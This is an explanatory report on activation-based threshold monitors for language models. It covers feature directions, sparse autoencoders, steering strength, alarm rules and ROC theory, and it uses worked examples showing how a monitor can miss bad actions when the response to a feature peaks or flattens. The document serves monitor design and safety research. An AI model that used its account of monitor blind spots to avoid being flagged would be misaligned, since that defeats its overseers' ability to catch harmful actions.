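# Feature directions, model responses and the limits of threshold monitors

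## Features, directions and monitors that raise an alarm at a threshold

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Researchers can read these lists while the model runs, and in many models they have found patterns that track a concept, such as unsafe code, deception or the Golden Gate Bridge. An activation monitor measures how strongly such a pattern is present and raises an alarm when the measurement passes a set value.

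Much of the appeal of these monitors is that they add almost no computation, because they use numbers the model has to compute anyway. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares a simple monitor on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,377 adjustable parameters, with ShieldGemma 2B, a separate model that screens text for harm and has about 2.6 billion. The small monitor performed better in that preliminary comparison.

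The design assumes that the behaviour becomes more likely as the pattern gets stronger, which is not always true. In the April 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a case in which amplifying an "unsafe and risky code" pattern suppressed the unsafe behaviour.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of them that most later work uses. Each token has a running activation called the residual stream. Every layer takes it as input, computes something and adds the result back in.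 At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Rotating the whole activation space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change what the model does. So we have no particular reason to expect the 400th number in an activation to stand for anything. Researchers instead look for directions, which are vectors in the activation space that are associated with a concept. A feature is a concept that the model represents, and its strength in a given activation is the length of the activation's projection onto the feature's direction.

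Suppose a toy residual stream has three entries, with an activation h = (3, 1, 2) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) of length 1. The projection of h onto v is the sum of their entry-by-entry products: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. An activation of (6, 3, 2) scores 6.0 on the same direction. An activation of (−4, 3, 9) scores zero despite its large entries, because it has no component along v.

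### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three meanings of it. The first is that pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", differ by roughly the same vector. The second is that a linear formula can recover the concept from the activation. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept in the output while leaving other concepts alone. A monitor requires only the second property, and steering requires the third.

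Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), emphasized two mathematical properties. Features combine by addition, and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A threshold depends on the second property, because without it a larger projection need not mean more of the concept.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reject the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that models represent all features linearly. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak version, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linearity should name the model, layer, feature and data. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) notes that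 the effects of steering along a straight line are less clear where the geometry is curved.

Even perfect linearity in a feature describes only how the model stores a concept. The later layers that turn the activation into words are not linear, so doubling the feature can double the behaviour, leave it unchanged or reduce it.

### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest way to find a feature direction is to take the difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate this with the concept "code safety". They run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the malicious average from the safe average. The result points from malicious towards safe, so a monitor for unsafe code would reverse its sign.

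A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns the direction from labelled examples. Training starts with arbitrary weights w, computes the projection h·w, converts that into a probability, and adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. This process uses any feature that helps predict the labels. Park and colleagues point out that if French text in the training data is disproportionately about men, a probe for French can also partly detect whether text is about men.

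A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of many feature directions. Each direction is multiplied by a number, and a penalty keeps most of these numbers at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. People or other models then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most, so a label like "unsafe and risky code" is an interpretation added afterwards.

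### Reading and steering

The same direction can be used for reading and steering. A monitor reads by computing the projection h·v. Researchers steer by replacing h with h + αv while the model runs, where α is the steering strength, and observing what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for both uses, applies these formulas to difference-of-means directions and probes after scaling each vector to length 1. It has to use two vectors for each SAE feature, because an SAE has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for rebuilding the activation from it.

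In the toy example, steering with α = 4 changes the activation from (3, 1, 2) to (5.4, 4.2, 2) and raises the score from 2.6 to 6.6. A monitor with its threshold at 5 would raise an alarm on the steered activation but not on the original.

Whether a steering strength of 4 is weak or strong depends on the model, and studies report strength in at least three units. One is the raw coefficient α, which *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes as the convention. Raw coefficients are hard to compare across models because activations differ in size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the average length of the residual stream at the steered layer on a handful of prompts and got about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A coefficient of 10 along a vector of length 1 is therefore under 1% of the typical activation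 length in Qwen and 29% in Llama. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) makes the same point about layers within one model.

Many recent papers therefore divide the coefficient by the length of the residual stream. They usually use an average length over many tokens, as in Anthropic's audit, but *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of the activation it is changing. The choice of length affects the result. On the Qwen model, a coefficient of 1,000 was 63% of the average activation length on prompt tokens but 119% of the average on the model's own answer tokens, which was only about 840.

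The third unit is a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, the highest value researchers have seen it reach on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature (fixed its value instead of adding to it) at ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Wu and colleagues also scale α by the maximum activation. This unit is the most useful for judging a monitor because it shows whether an experiment stayed within the natural range, the strengths that occur without steering. The toy push of α = 4 is 107% of the length of h, but it is only half the maximum if the feature reaches 8 on ordinary text.

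### Threshold monitors and their errors

A threshold monitor raises an alarm when a feature's strength or a probe's score exceeds a set value. A transcript contains thousands of tokens, so the monitor also needs a rule for combining their scores. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took the maximum activation of each chosen SAE feature over a transcript and flagged the transcript if that maximum fell in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting groups, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept.

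Two rates describe such a monitor. The true positive rate is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that set it off. Lowering the threshold raises both the true and false positive rates. An operator with limited staff to review alarms typically sets a maximum false positive rate and accepts the true positive rate that results. Repeated checks make that maximum easier to exceed than it seems. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks becomes a 40% chance of at least one over the whole task.

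The AUROC, a common summary of a probe's performance, does not take the threshold into account. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao tested a monitor for hijacked software agents that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The sample was small, just under the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, but it is enough to show that a monitor's good ranking does not guarantee a useful alarm.

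Misses are also harder to study than false alarms. Researchers can find false alarms by reading the transcripts that a monitor flagged, but to count misses they must first find the behaviour by other means. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2024 that they had found it easier to check whether a concept was present when a feature fired than whether the feature fired when the concept was present.

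### Four shapes of response

A response curve plots the rate of a behaviour against feature strength or steering strength. Most of the curves discussed below take one of four forms.

Threshold monitors rely on a behaviour increasing steadily with the strength of its feature. If it does, the transcripts above the threshold are the worst ones.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as adding a constant amount to a concept's log-odds for each unit of strength. The concept's probability therefore follows a saturating curve, which rises and then levels off. Starting from 50%, steps of one log-odds unit raise the probability to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. If the threshold is on the flat part of the curve, the monitor raises no alarm at lower activations where the behaviour is already about as common as it will get.

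A step-like curve stays near zero and then jumps within a narrow range of strengths. A small error in setting the threshold can therefore mean that the monitor catches very little instead of nearly everything.

The fourth curve is non-monotonic. It rises to a peak and then falls. Above the peak, a stronger feature goes with less of the behaviour, so a high threshold selects the wrong transcripts. Under steering, some falls are trivial. Strong enough steering reduces the output to gibberish (coherence collapse), and a model that writes gibberish can't carry out a cyberattack. A fall is therefore interesting only if the model's output is still coherent.

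### Observed and interventional curves

Researchers can draw a response curve in two ways. They can record feature strength in ordinary use and note how often the behaviour occurs at each strength, which gives the observed curve. Or they can set the strength themselves by steering, which gives the interventional curve.

A monitor's miss rate depends on the observed curve and on how often each strength occurs. The invented figures below cover 10,000 transcripts and two possible observed curves.

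| Feature strength | Transcripts | Behaviour rate if the curve rises | Cases | Behaviour rate if the curve rises and falls | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 0.1% | 9 |
| 2 to 4 | 800 | 5% | 40 | 5% | 40 |
| 4 to 6 | 150 | 20% | 30 | 20% | 30 |
| 6 to 8 | 50 | 60% | 30 | 4% | 2 |

With the threshold at 6, the monitor misses 79 of 81 cases (98%) on the curve that rises and falls. On the rising curve it misses 79 of 109 (72%), because weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Lowering the threshold to 4 cuts the miss rates to 60% and 45%, respectively, but adds 150 alarms. A steering experiment doesn't provide the transcript counts or the observed rates.

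The two curves can also have different shapes. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, meaning that a concept becomes readable in the activation, from its use, meaning that later layers rely on it to produce the output. A feature can therefore track a behaviour closely but have no effect on it when researchers amplify the feature. Steering can also have a large effect at strengths the feature never reaches by itself. In ordinary use, whatever raises the feature, such as a user's request for exploit code, may also affect the behaviour by other routes. Steering raises the feature without that cause, often at every token at once.

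A fall in an interventional curve shows that the model contains some process by which a stronger feature can lead to less of the behaviour. That process may not operate at natural strengths, so the fall does not prove that a monitor misses anything. If the process does operate at natural strengths, or if the response levels off or jumps, how much of the behaviour does a monitor miss when it raises its alarm only at high feature strength?

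## What theory predicts about response curves and thresholds

The mathematics of how a model turns scores into words explains why a behaviour can peak and then decline as a feature gets stronger. If an operator knows the observed curve, a theorem from 1933 gives the best rule for raising alarms, which is not always a threshold.

### How a stronger feature can make an action less likely

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a token can become less likely while its logit is rising if another token's logit rises faster.

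A hypothetical model can carry on with ordinary work, take a bad action, or refuse. It has a feature for danger with strength α. Ordinary work has a logit of 2 at every strength, the bad action has a logit of α, and refusal has a logit of 2α − 4. Increasing α raises the logits of both the bad action and refusal, but refusal starts lower and rises twice as fast.

| α | Ordinary work | Bad action | Refusal | Bad action or refusal |
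|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The probability of the bad action rises until α = 3, because it takes more probability from ordinary work than it loses to refusal. Beyond 3 the probability falls, and at α = 6 it is back at its starting value because the model refuses 88% of the time, not because its output has become incoherent. Steering experiments on open models have produced curves with this kind of peak.

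The last column, however, only rises. Scoring a model's outputs for any response to danger would give a saturating curve, while counting the bad actions in those same outputs would give a curve with a peak.

### The theorems on steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that single tokens behave this way in a simplified language model. The model has no layers after the point of steering. It stores one vector for each context and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the logits. Its vocabulary is split into concepts of equal size that share no tokens, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after one from any other concept. The proof also assumes that the trained model's probabilities exactly match those in its data.

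Steering with a difference-of-means vector then multiplies each token's original probability by e^(αM) and rescales the results to add up to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after contexts that express the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting contexts. A token with a probability of 20% after the target contexts and 2% after the contrasting ones has M = ln 10, or about 2.3. Tokens in the target concept have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or below.

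As α increases, a token's probability p changes at the rate p × (M − the average M), where the average weights every token by its current probability. Raising α moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average rises steadily. Each token's probability therefore rises until the average passes its M, then falls. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability always rises, and those with the lowest, whose probability always falls. In the three-option example, the values of M are 0, 1 and 2, and the average passes 1 at α = 3, where the probability of the bad action peaks.

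The peak's position depends on the prompt. Suppose a different prompt makes refusal more likely from the start, so that the refusal logit is 2α − 1. The probability of the bad action then peaks at α = 1.5 instead of 3, and the peak is 0.23 instead of 0.58. By α = 3 the probability has fallen to 0.11. An operator who finds the most dangerous strength on one kind of prompt can't assume it is the same on another.

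Taimeskhanov and colleagues then added up the probabilities of all the tokens in the target concept. The log-odds of this total grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. That difference is always positive, so the total rises towards 1 along a roughly S-shaped curve, even though the probabilities of most tokens in the concept rise and then fall. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reaches a similar curve by assuming the rate is constant.

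Other concepts have no such guarantee. If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest values of M, its probability approaches zero under extreme steering in either direction, so it must peak in between. (The paper's commentary describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula and proof give zero.) The theorem therefore predicts saturation if the behaviour is exactly the concept that the direction stands for, but allows a peak if the behaviour is a neighbouring concept or only one way of expressing the concept.

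The theorems cover only the next token. An agent that attacks a server writes thousands of tokens, and the probability of the whole attack is the product of their probabilities, each of which can peak at a different strength. The theorems don't show how that product varies with strength.

According to another theorem, steering with a small strength α increases the model's average prediction error on the training data by an amount proportional to α², so doubling α quadruples the increase. The researchers also steered models towards "evil" and found that the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as α increased.

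### Why very strong steering gives the same output for every prompt

Real transformers have many layers after the point of steering, and each layer operates on a normalized copy of the residual stream. Normalization rescales the activation to a standard length, which preserves its direction but discards its size.

For example, dividing the toy activation h = (3, 1, 2) by its length leaves a component of 0.69 along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Steering with α = 4 raises this normalized component to 0.93, with a raw score of 6.6. Steering with α = 40 raises the raw score to 42.6, but the normalized component only reaches 0.998, and it can never exceed 1. A monitor that reads the raw score would record a sixfold increase from α = 4 to α = 40, while the next layer would receive almost the same input.

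Taimeskhanov and colleagues used this property to find what happens to the logits as α grows without limit. Because each later layer receives a normalized input, what it adds to the residual stream is bounded, so the steering term αv eventually outweighs both the original activation and everything that later layers add. A final normalization removes the steering term's size. The logits then depend only on the direction v and the model's output matrix, and are the same for every prompt.

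Every response curve must therefore flatten at extreme strengths, whatever its shape at lower ones. The level at which it flattens can't be used to predict behavior in ordinary use, because by then the model ignores its prompt and can't carry out a task. The natural range of strengths may be far below this limit. If a feature makes up a small part of an activation's length, doubling the feature nearly doubles its strength in the next layer's input, so normalization alone causes little saturation.

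### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models, ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. For most experiments, they built each direction from 500 passages that expressed the concept and 500 that the model itself had written from an empty prompt.

To test the theorem about single tokens, they tracked the eight most probable tokens at a steering strength of 200. As steering got stronger, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose to a peak and then fell, while a few rose throughout. The selection leaves out any token that had already faded by 200, so it probably understates how common peaks are. The pattern held across models and concepts, although steering in early layers often promoted tokens unrelated to the concept.

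The evidence for the S-shaped curve is weaker. At each strength, the researchers generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. In their appendix, they describe the prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and Llama 2 was less consistent than other models. In some cases the steered model ended up writing dashes and full stops.

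Scoring errors can make a response curve appear to reverse even when the concept itself does not reverse in the steered model, and they produced one of the irregular curves. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge, with examples of related words that should not count, removed much of the early rise.

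The original prompt told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. These tests therefore support only the claim that words related to a concept usually become more common and then level off. They don't measure whether a model acts on the concept, and in the three-option example the action declines while the concept saturates.

### When a threshold is the best rule

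An operator has to choose which feature strengths to flag, whatever produces the observed curve. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of bad transcripts that have a given feature strength divided by the share of harmless transcripts that have it. A ratio of 6 means that the strength is six times as common among bad transcripts as among harmless ones.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all rules with the same false positive rate, the one that flags the highest likelihood ratios catches the most cases. Suppose a monitor flags some strengths with a ratio of 2 and ignores others with a ratio of 6. The operator can swap one group for the other in amounts that keep the number of false alarms constant, and the swapped part then catches three times as many bad transcripts. Once no such swap is possible, no other rule with the same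 false positive rate catches more.

A threshold is the best rule at every false positive rate if the likelihood ratio never falls as strength increases, a condition called a monotone likelihood ratio. If r is the observed behaviour rate at some strength, the likelihood ratio there is proportional to r/(1 − r), so it rises and falls with the observed behaviour rate.

Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, link this to the standard plot of a monitor's performance. A ROC curve shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low, and AUROC is the area under it. They proved that three statements are equivalent:

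- the observed behaviour rate never falls as the score increases;
- the likelihood ratio never falls;
- the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it gets flatter, or at least no steeper, from left to right.

A stretch where the ROC curve gets steeper is therefore a sign that the behaviour rate falls somewhere as the feature gets stronger. It isn't proof, because curves from finite samples usually have small dents of this kind caused by chance. Applying an increasing function, such as a logarithm, to the score doesn't remove a real dent, because the transcripts stay in the same order.

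*Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) gives a small example in which a threshold can catch fewer positives than the likelihood-ratio rule. The score is divided into three ranges, each holding a third of the negative cases. From lowest to highest, the ranges hold 1/18, 10/18 and 7/18 of the positives. If a rule may flag a third of the negatives, a threshold takes the top range and catches 39% of the positives, while the likelihood-ratio rule takes the middle range and catches 56%. If the rule may flag two-thirds, both rules take the upper two ranges and catch 94%. In this example, the threshold does worse only when the operator wants few false alarms, which is how operators typically run monitors.

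The likelihood ratio can fall at high scores even if nothing inside the model suppresses the behaviour. Gneiting and Vogel note that when the scores of both groups follow bell curves, the ROC curve is concave only if the bell curves have the same spread. Suppose harmless transcripts have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad transcripts have an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Scores above about 2.3 are then proportionally more common among the harmless transcripts, and a threshold of 3 flags 0.13% of harmless transcripts and 0.003% of bad ones. This could happen if the bad actions all come from similar tasks, while the harmless transcripts include everything from recipes to lectures on computer viruses.

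### Medical markers that signal disease at both ends

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades, usually in reverse, with the middle of the range healthy and both extremes dangerous. *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve to Determine the Normal Hemoglobin Range* points out, for example, that both low and high haemoglobin in pregnancy can lead to low birth weight. Pérez-Fernández, Martínez-Camblor and Corral-Blanco (2025), presenting *movieROC*, a software package for displaying classification rules, explain that the standard ROC curve assumes the risk of disease either only rises or only falls as the marker increases, and therefore assumes a one-sided cut-off.

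In *ROC curve generalization for non-monotone relationships*, Martínez-Camblor, Corral and colleagues describe an extreme case from the statistician Jørgen Hilden. Half of the patients with a disease have marker values below 80, the other half have values above 120, and every healthy person falls in between. Using a single cut-off on the value gives an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, although the marker separates the two groups perfectly. A single cut-off on the distance from 100 would classify everyone correctly.

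Their own method counts everyone outside a pair of cut-offs as positive and, for each false positive rate, chooses the pair that catches the most cases. They applied it to white blood cell counts in 188 critically ill children, 12 of whom had a high risk of death according to two clinical scores. The area under the curve was 0.520 with a single cut-off and 0.740 with a pair. Flagging counts below 10,200 or above 24,900 caught 75% of the high-risk children and correctly cleared 64% of the others.

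With only 12 high-risk children, those figures are imprecise. A second cut-off also makes it easier for the method to fit chance patterns, and Martínez-Camblor and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates the value of a nearly useless marker. Adding an upper limit to an activation monitor carries the same risk, so the limits should be chosen on one set of transcripts and tested on another.

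When a behaviour peaks at middling strengths, the monitor flags the band between two cut-offs and ignores both ends. The usual rule in medicine flags both extremes, so it can't produce this band. Martínez-Camblor and Pérez-Fernández (2025), in *The gROC curve and the optimal classification*, proved that flagging both extremes is as good as the best possible rule when the optimal transformation of the score has no peak in the middle of its range. A behaviour that rises and then falls has such a peak, so it doesn't meet this condition.

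### A monitor that flags the wrong transcripts

Consider an invented set of 10,000 transcripts, divided into four bins of increasing feature strength. It contains 170 bad actions.

| Bin | Transcripts | Bad actions | Behaviour rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 1.8 |
| 4 (strongest) | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

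The Neyman–Pearson rule would flag bin 2 first, then bin 3, bin 1 and finally bin 4, but a threshold has to flag bin 4 first.

| Rule | Alarms | Bad actions caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by strength | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Top 5% | 500 | 12 | 7% |
| Top 20% | 2,000 | 162 | 95% |
| Bin 2 only | 1,500 | 150 | 88% |
| Bins 2 and 3 | 1,900 | 162 | 95% |

The AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.87, which Gneiting and Vogel label "strong". Most bad actions score higher than most harmless transcripts because 80% of the transcripts are in the weakest bin. The rare transcripts with the highest scores barely affect the AUROC, but a strict threshold flags them first. Gao's hijacking monitor also had a high AUROC and a useless threshold, though possibly for a different reason.

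An operator who can review only 500 transcripts would find more bad actions by choosing them at random from the top 2,000 than by taking the 500 strongest. The random selection would contain about 40 on average, while the 500 strongest contain 12. A random 500 from bin 2 would contain 50 on average. Gneiting and Vogel describe a standard procedure that merges neighbouring bins whenever the stronger one has a lower behaviour rate. Here it combines bins 2, 3 and 4 into one group with a rate of 8.1%, which leads to the random selection from the top 2,000.

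Lowering the threshold matters much more here than adding an upper limit. Moving from the top 5% to the top 20% raises the share caught from 7% to 95%. Ignoring bin 4 as well removes only 100 of the 2,000 alarms, and it is risky because finding no bad actions among 100 transcripts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A new kind of prompt can also move the peak, so an operator who has time for those 100 reviews has good reason to keep them.

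### What flat stretches and steps do to a threshold

A saturating response curve makes a high threshold pointless, though it doesn't cause the threshold to flag the wrong transcripts. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) notes that the ROC curve is a straight line wherever the likelihood ratio is constant. Along that line, every reduction in false alarms brings a proportional increase in missed cases.

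Suppose the behaviour rate is 30% at every strength above 4, and 400 transcripts lie above that point. Flagging all of them catches 120 cases. Raising the threshold until only the 100 strongest remain catches 30 cases, and 30% of the alarms are correct, as before. A high threshold can still make sense if the operator has time for only 100 reviews, but the transcripts it selects are no more likely to show the behaviour than 100 chosen at random from the 400.

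A step-like curve is flat on both sides of its jump, so its ROC curve has two nearly straight parts that meet at a corner. The best threshold is usually at the step. For example, suppose half of the transcripts above strength 4 contain the behaviour and almost none below it do. If 500 transcripts are above 4 and 100 are above 5, a threshold at 4 catches 250 cases, while a threshold at 5 catches 50. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 would catch hardly any more cases but add an alarm for every transcript between 3 and 4.

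The prompt can also change the steering strength at which a behaviour becomes likely. In the model from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steering and examples in the prompt both add to a behaviour's log-odds. Suppose the log-odds start at −5 and each unit of steering strength adds 2. The behaviour then reaches 50% probability at a strength of 2.5. If examples in the prompt add 4, it reaches 50% at a strength of 0.5. With those examples, a strength of 1.5 gives a probability of 88%, but a monitor with its threshold at 2.5 would raise no alarm.

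The researchers tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 128 examples of answers from personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist. For combinations they had held back from fitting, the fitted model's predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. The behaviours were answers to yes-or-no questions, and they fitted the model to averages over many prompts. The fitted model holds only within a limited range of steering strengths, beyond which the responses stop rising steadily.

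### How two contexts can reverse a curve

The best rule depends on the observed curve, while the theorems on steering describe the interventional curve. An invented example with two contexts shows how much the two curves can differ. An ordinary agentic task contains little explicit talk of danger, so a danger feature stays weak, but the agent has many opportunities to do harm. An open request for harm activates the feature strongly, but it also triggers the refusals that developers have trained into the model.

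| Context | Natural strength | Bad rate at strength 1 | Bad rate at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks | 1 | 10% (natural) | 20% (steered) |
| Open requests for harm | 3 | 0.5% (steered) | 1% (natural) |

Steering from strength 1 to 3 doubles the rate of bad actions in both agentic tasks and open requests. With equal numbers of each, the average rises from 5.25% to 10.5%. But in ordinary use, all the transcripts at strength 1 are agentic tasks and all those at strength 3 are open requests, so the observed rate falls from 10% to 1%. If there are 1,000 transcripts of each kind, a threshold at 2 catches 10 of 110 bad actions, which the operator could not have predicted from a steering experiment.

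These numbers can be explained without an unusual mechanism. Steering adds 0.8 to the log-odds in agentic tasks and 0.7 in open requests, which is close to the constant effect that *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* assumes. The reversal occurs because the context changes the feature's strength and also affects the behaviour by another route. The two curves would agree if that other route did not exist and steering changed the activation in the same way as natural variation does.

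Setting a separate threshold for each context would help only if the feature's strength varied within a context. In this example the feature has the same strength on every agentic task, so it cannot distinguish the bad ones from the rest. The operator would have to review agentic tasks at random or use a different signal.

The reverse can also happen, where amplifying a feature reduces bad actions but a threshold on that feature still catches most of them. Suppose agentic tasks have a natural feature strength of 3 and a bad-action rate of 10%, which would rise to 20% if researchers reduced the strength to 1. Open requests have a natural strength of 1 and a bad-action rate of 1%, which would fall to 0.5% if researchers raised the strength to 3. Raising the strength from 1 to 3 therefore halves the rate in both contexts, but with 1,000 transcripts of each kind, a threshold at 2 catches 100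 of the 110 bad actions.

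## Experiments that vary steering strength in open models

Researchers measure an interventional curve with a steering sweep, in which they steer a model at a series of strengths and record how often the behaviour occurs at each one. Published sweeps have produced curves with near-straight lines, sudden jumps and peaks. Most of the peaks occur close to strengths at which the model's output breaks down, so they are weak evidence about what a monitor would miss in ordinary use.

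### How a steering sweep works

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical set-up. The researchers split 100 test items in half, computed a difference-of-means direction from one half and tested on the other. They scaled the vector to length 1 and added it at layer 40, which left half the network to act on it. The model always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so any difference between outputs came from the steering. The researchers also ran the model at zero strength to check that the set-up reproduced its ordinary answers.

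Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that steering Llama 3.1 8B in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while steering in late layers had little effect.

The effect also depends on which tokens the researchers steer. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen model towards acting autonomously. Steering only while the model was writing its response had no measurable effect. Steering the prompt tokens as well, at the same strength, made the model act on its own about seven times as often as usual.

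Every sweep of steering strength needs a coherence check, because gibberish scores zero on almost any behaviour. Researchers use a judge model's rating, a test of general knowledge, or perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict. Perplexity misses repetition, a common kind of collapse. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found that strong steering made Gemma 3 1B repeat itself, as in "contentment contentment". Repeated words are easy to predict, so in one version of the model, perplexity under strong steering was a third of what it was under weak steering.

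A random-direction control adds a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the behaviour falls as far as it does under steering, the cause is the size of the disturbance, not the concept. This control can be too lenient, because later layers may barely respond to a random vector. Steering with a direction for an unrelated concept is a stricter control.

### Anthropic's 2024 sweep and a later check

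Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the effects of steering, which the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had only illustrated. The researchers steered 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is not an open model. They tested each feature at nine strengths, with factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range.

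*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives sample outputs for a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". The model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. At a steering factor of 5, it completed the sentence and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it rambled about elementary school teachers instead of the nurse.

Within the usable range, many effects matched the features' labels. For example, a "pro-life" feature increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But as the steering factor for "gender bias awareness" went from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Anthropic pointed out that a feature's label may not match its effect on the output. The measurements were noisy, with ten samples per question.

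In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues repeated the basic demonstrations with Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs. Amplifying a coffee feature changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, as expected. Other features were less orderly:

- With a tennis feature, the model's favourite sport was baseball without steering, soccer at a strength of 1 and tennis at 2.
- With a feature for coffee's effects on health, the favourite drink was coffee at 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and the grammar began to fail at 8.
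- With a feature for pigeons and "airborne topics", the model's example of a bird was an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, and never a pigeon.

Each of these results is a single text from one prompt. They show that a response can change in unexpected ways as steering strength increases, but not how often this happens.

### Responses that keep rising

The most linear responses to steering strength come from *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers steered 14 models, including two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, along difference-of-means directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. At each strength, the model rated statements from a standard moral questionnaire. The researchers calculated the average rating implied by the model's probabilities for the possible answers, then fitted a straight line to that average against steering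 strength for each of the 70 pairs of model and moral concern.

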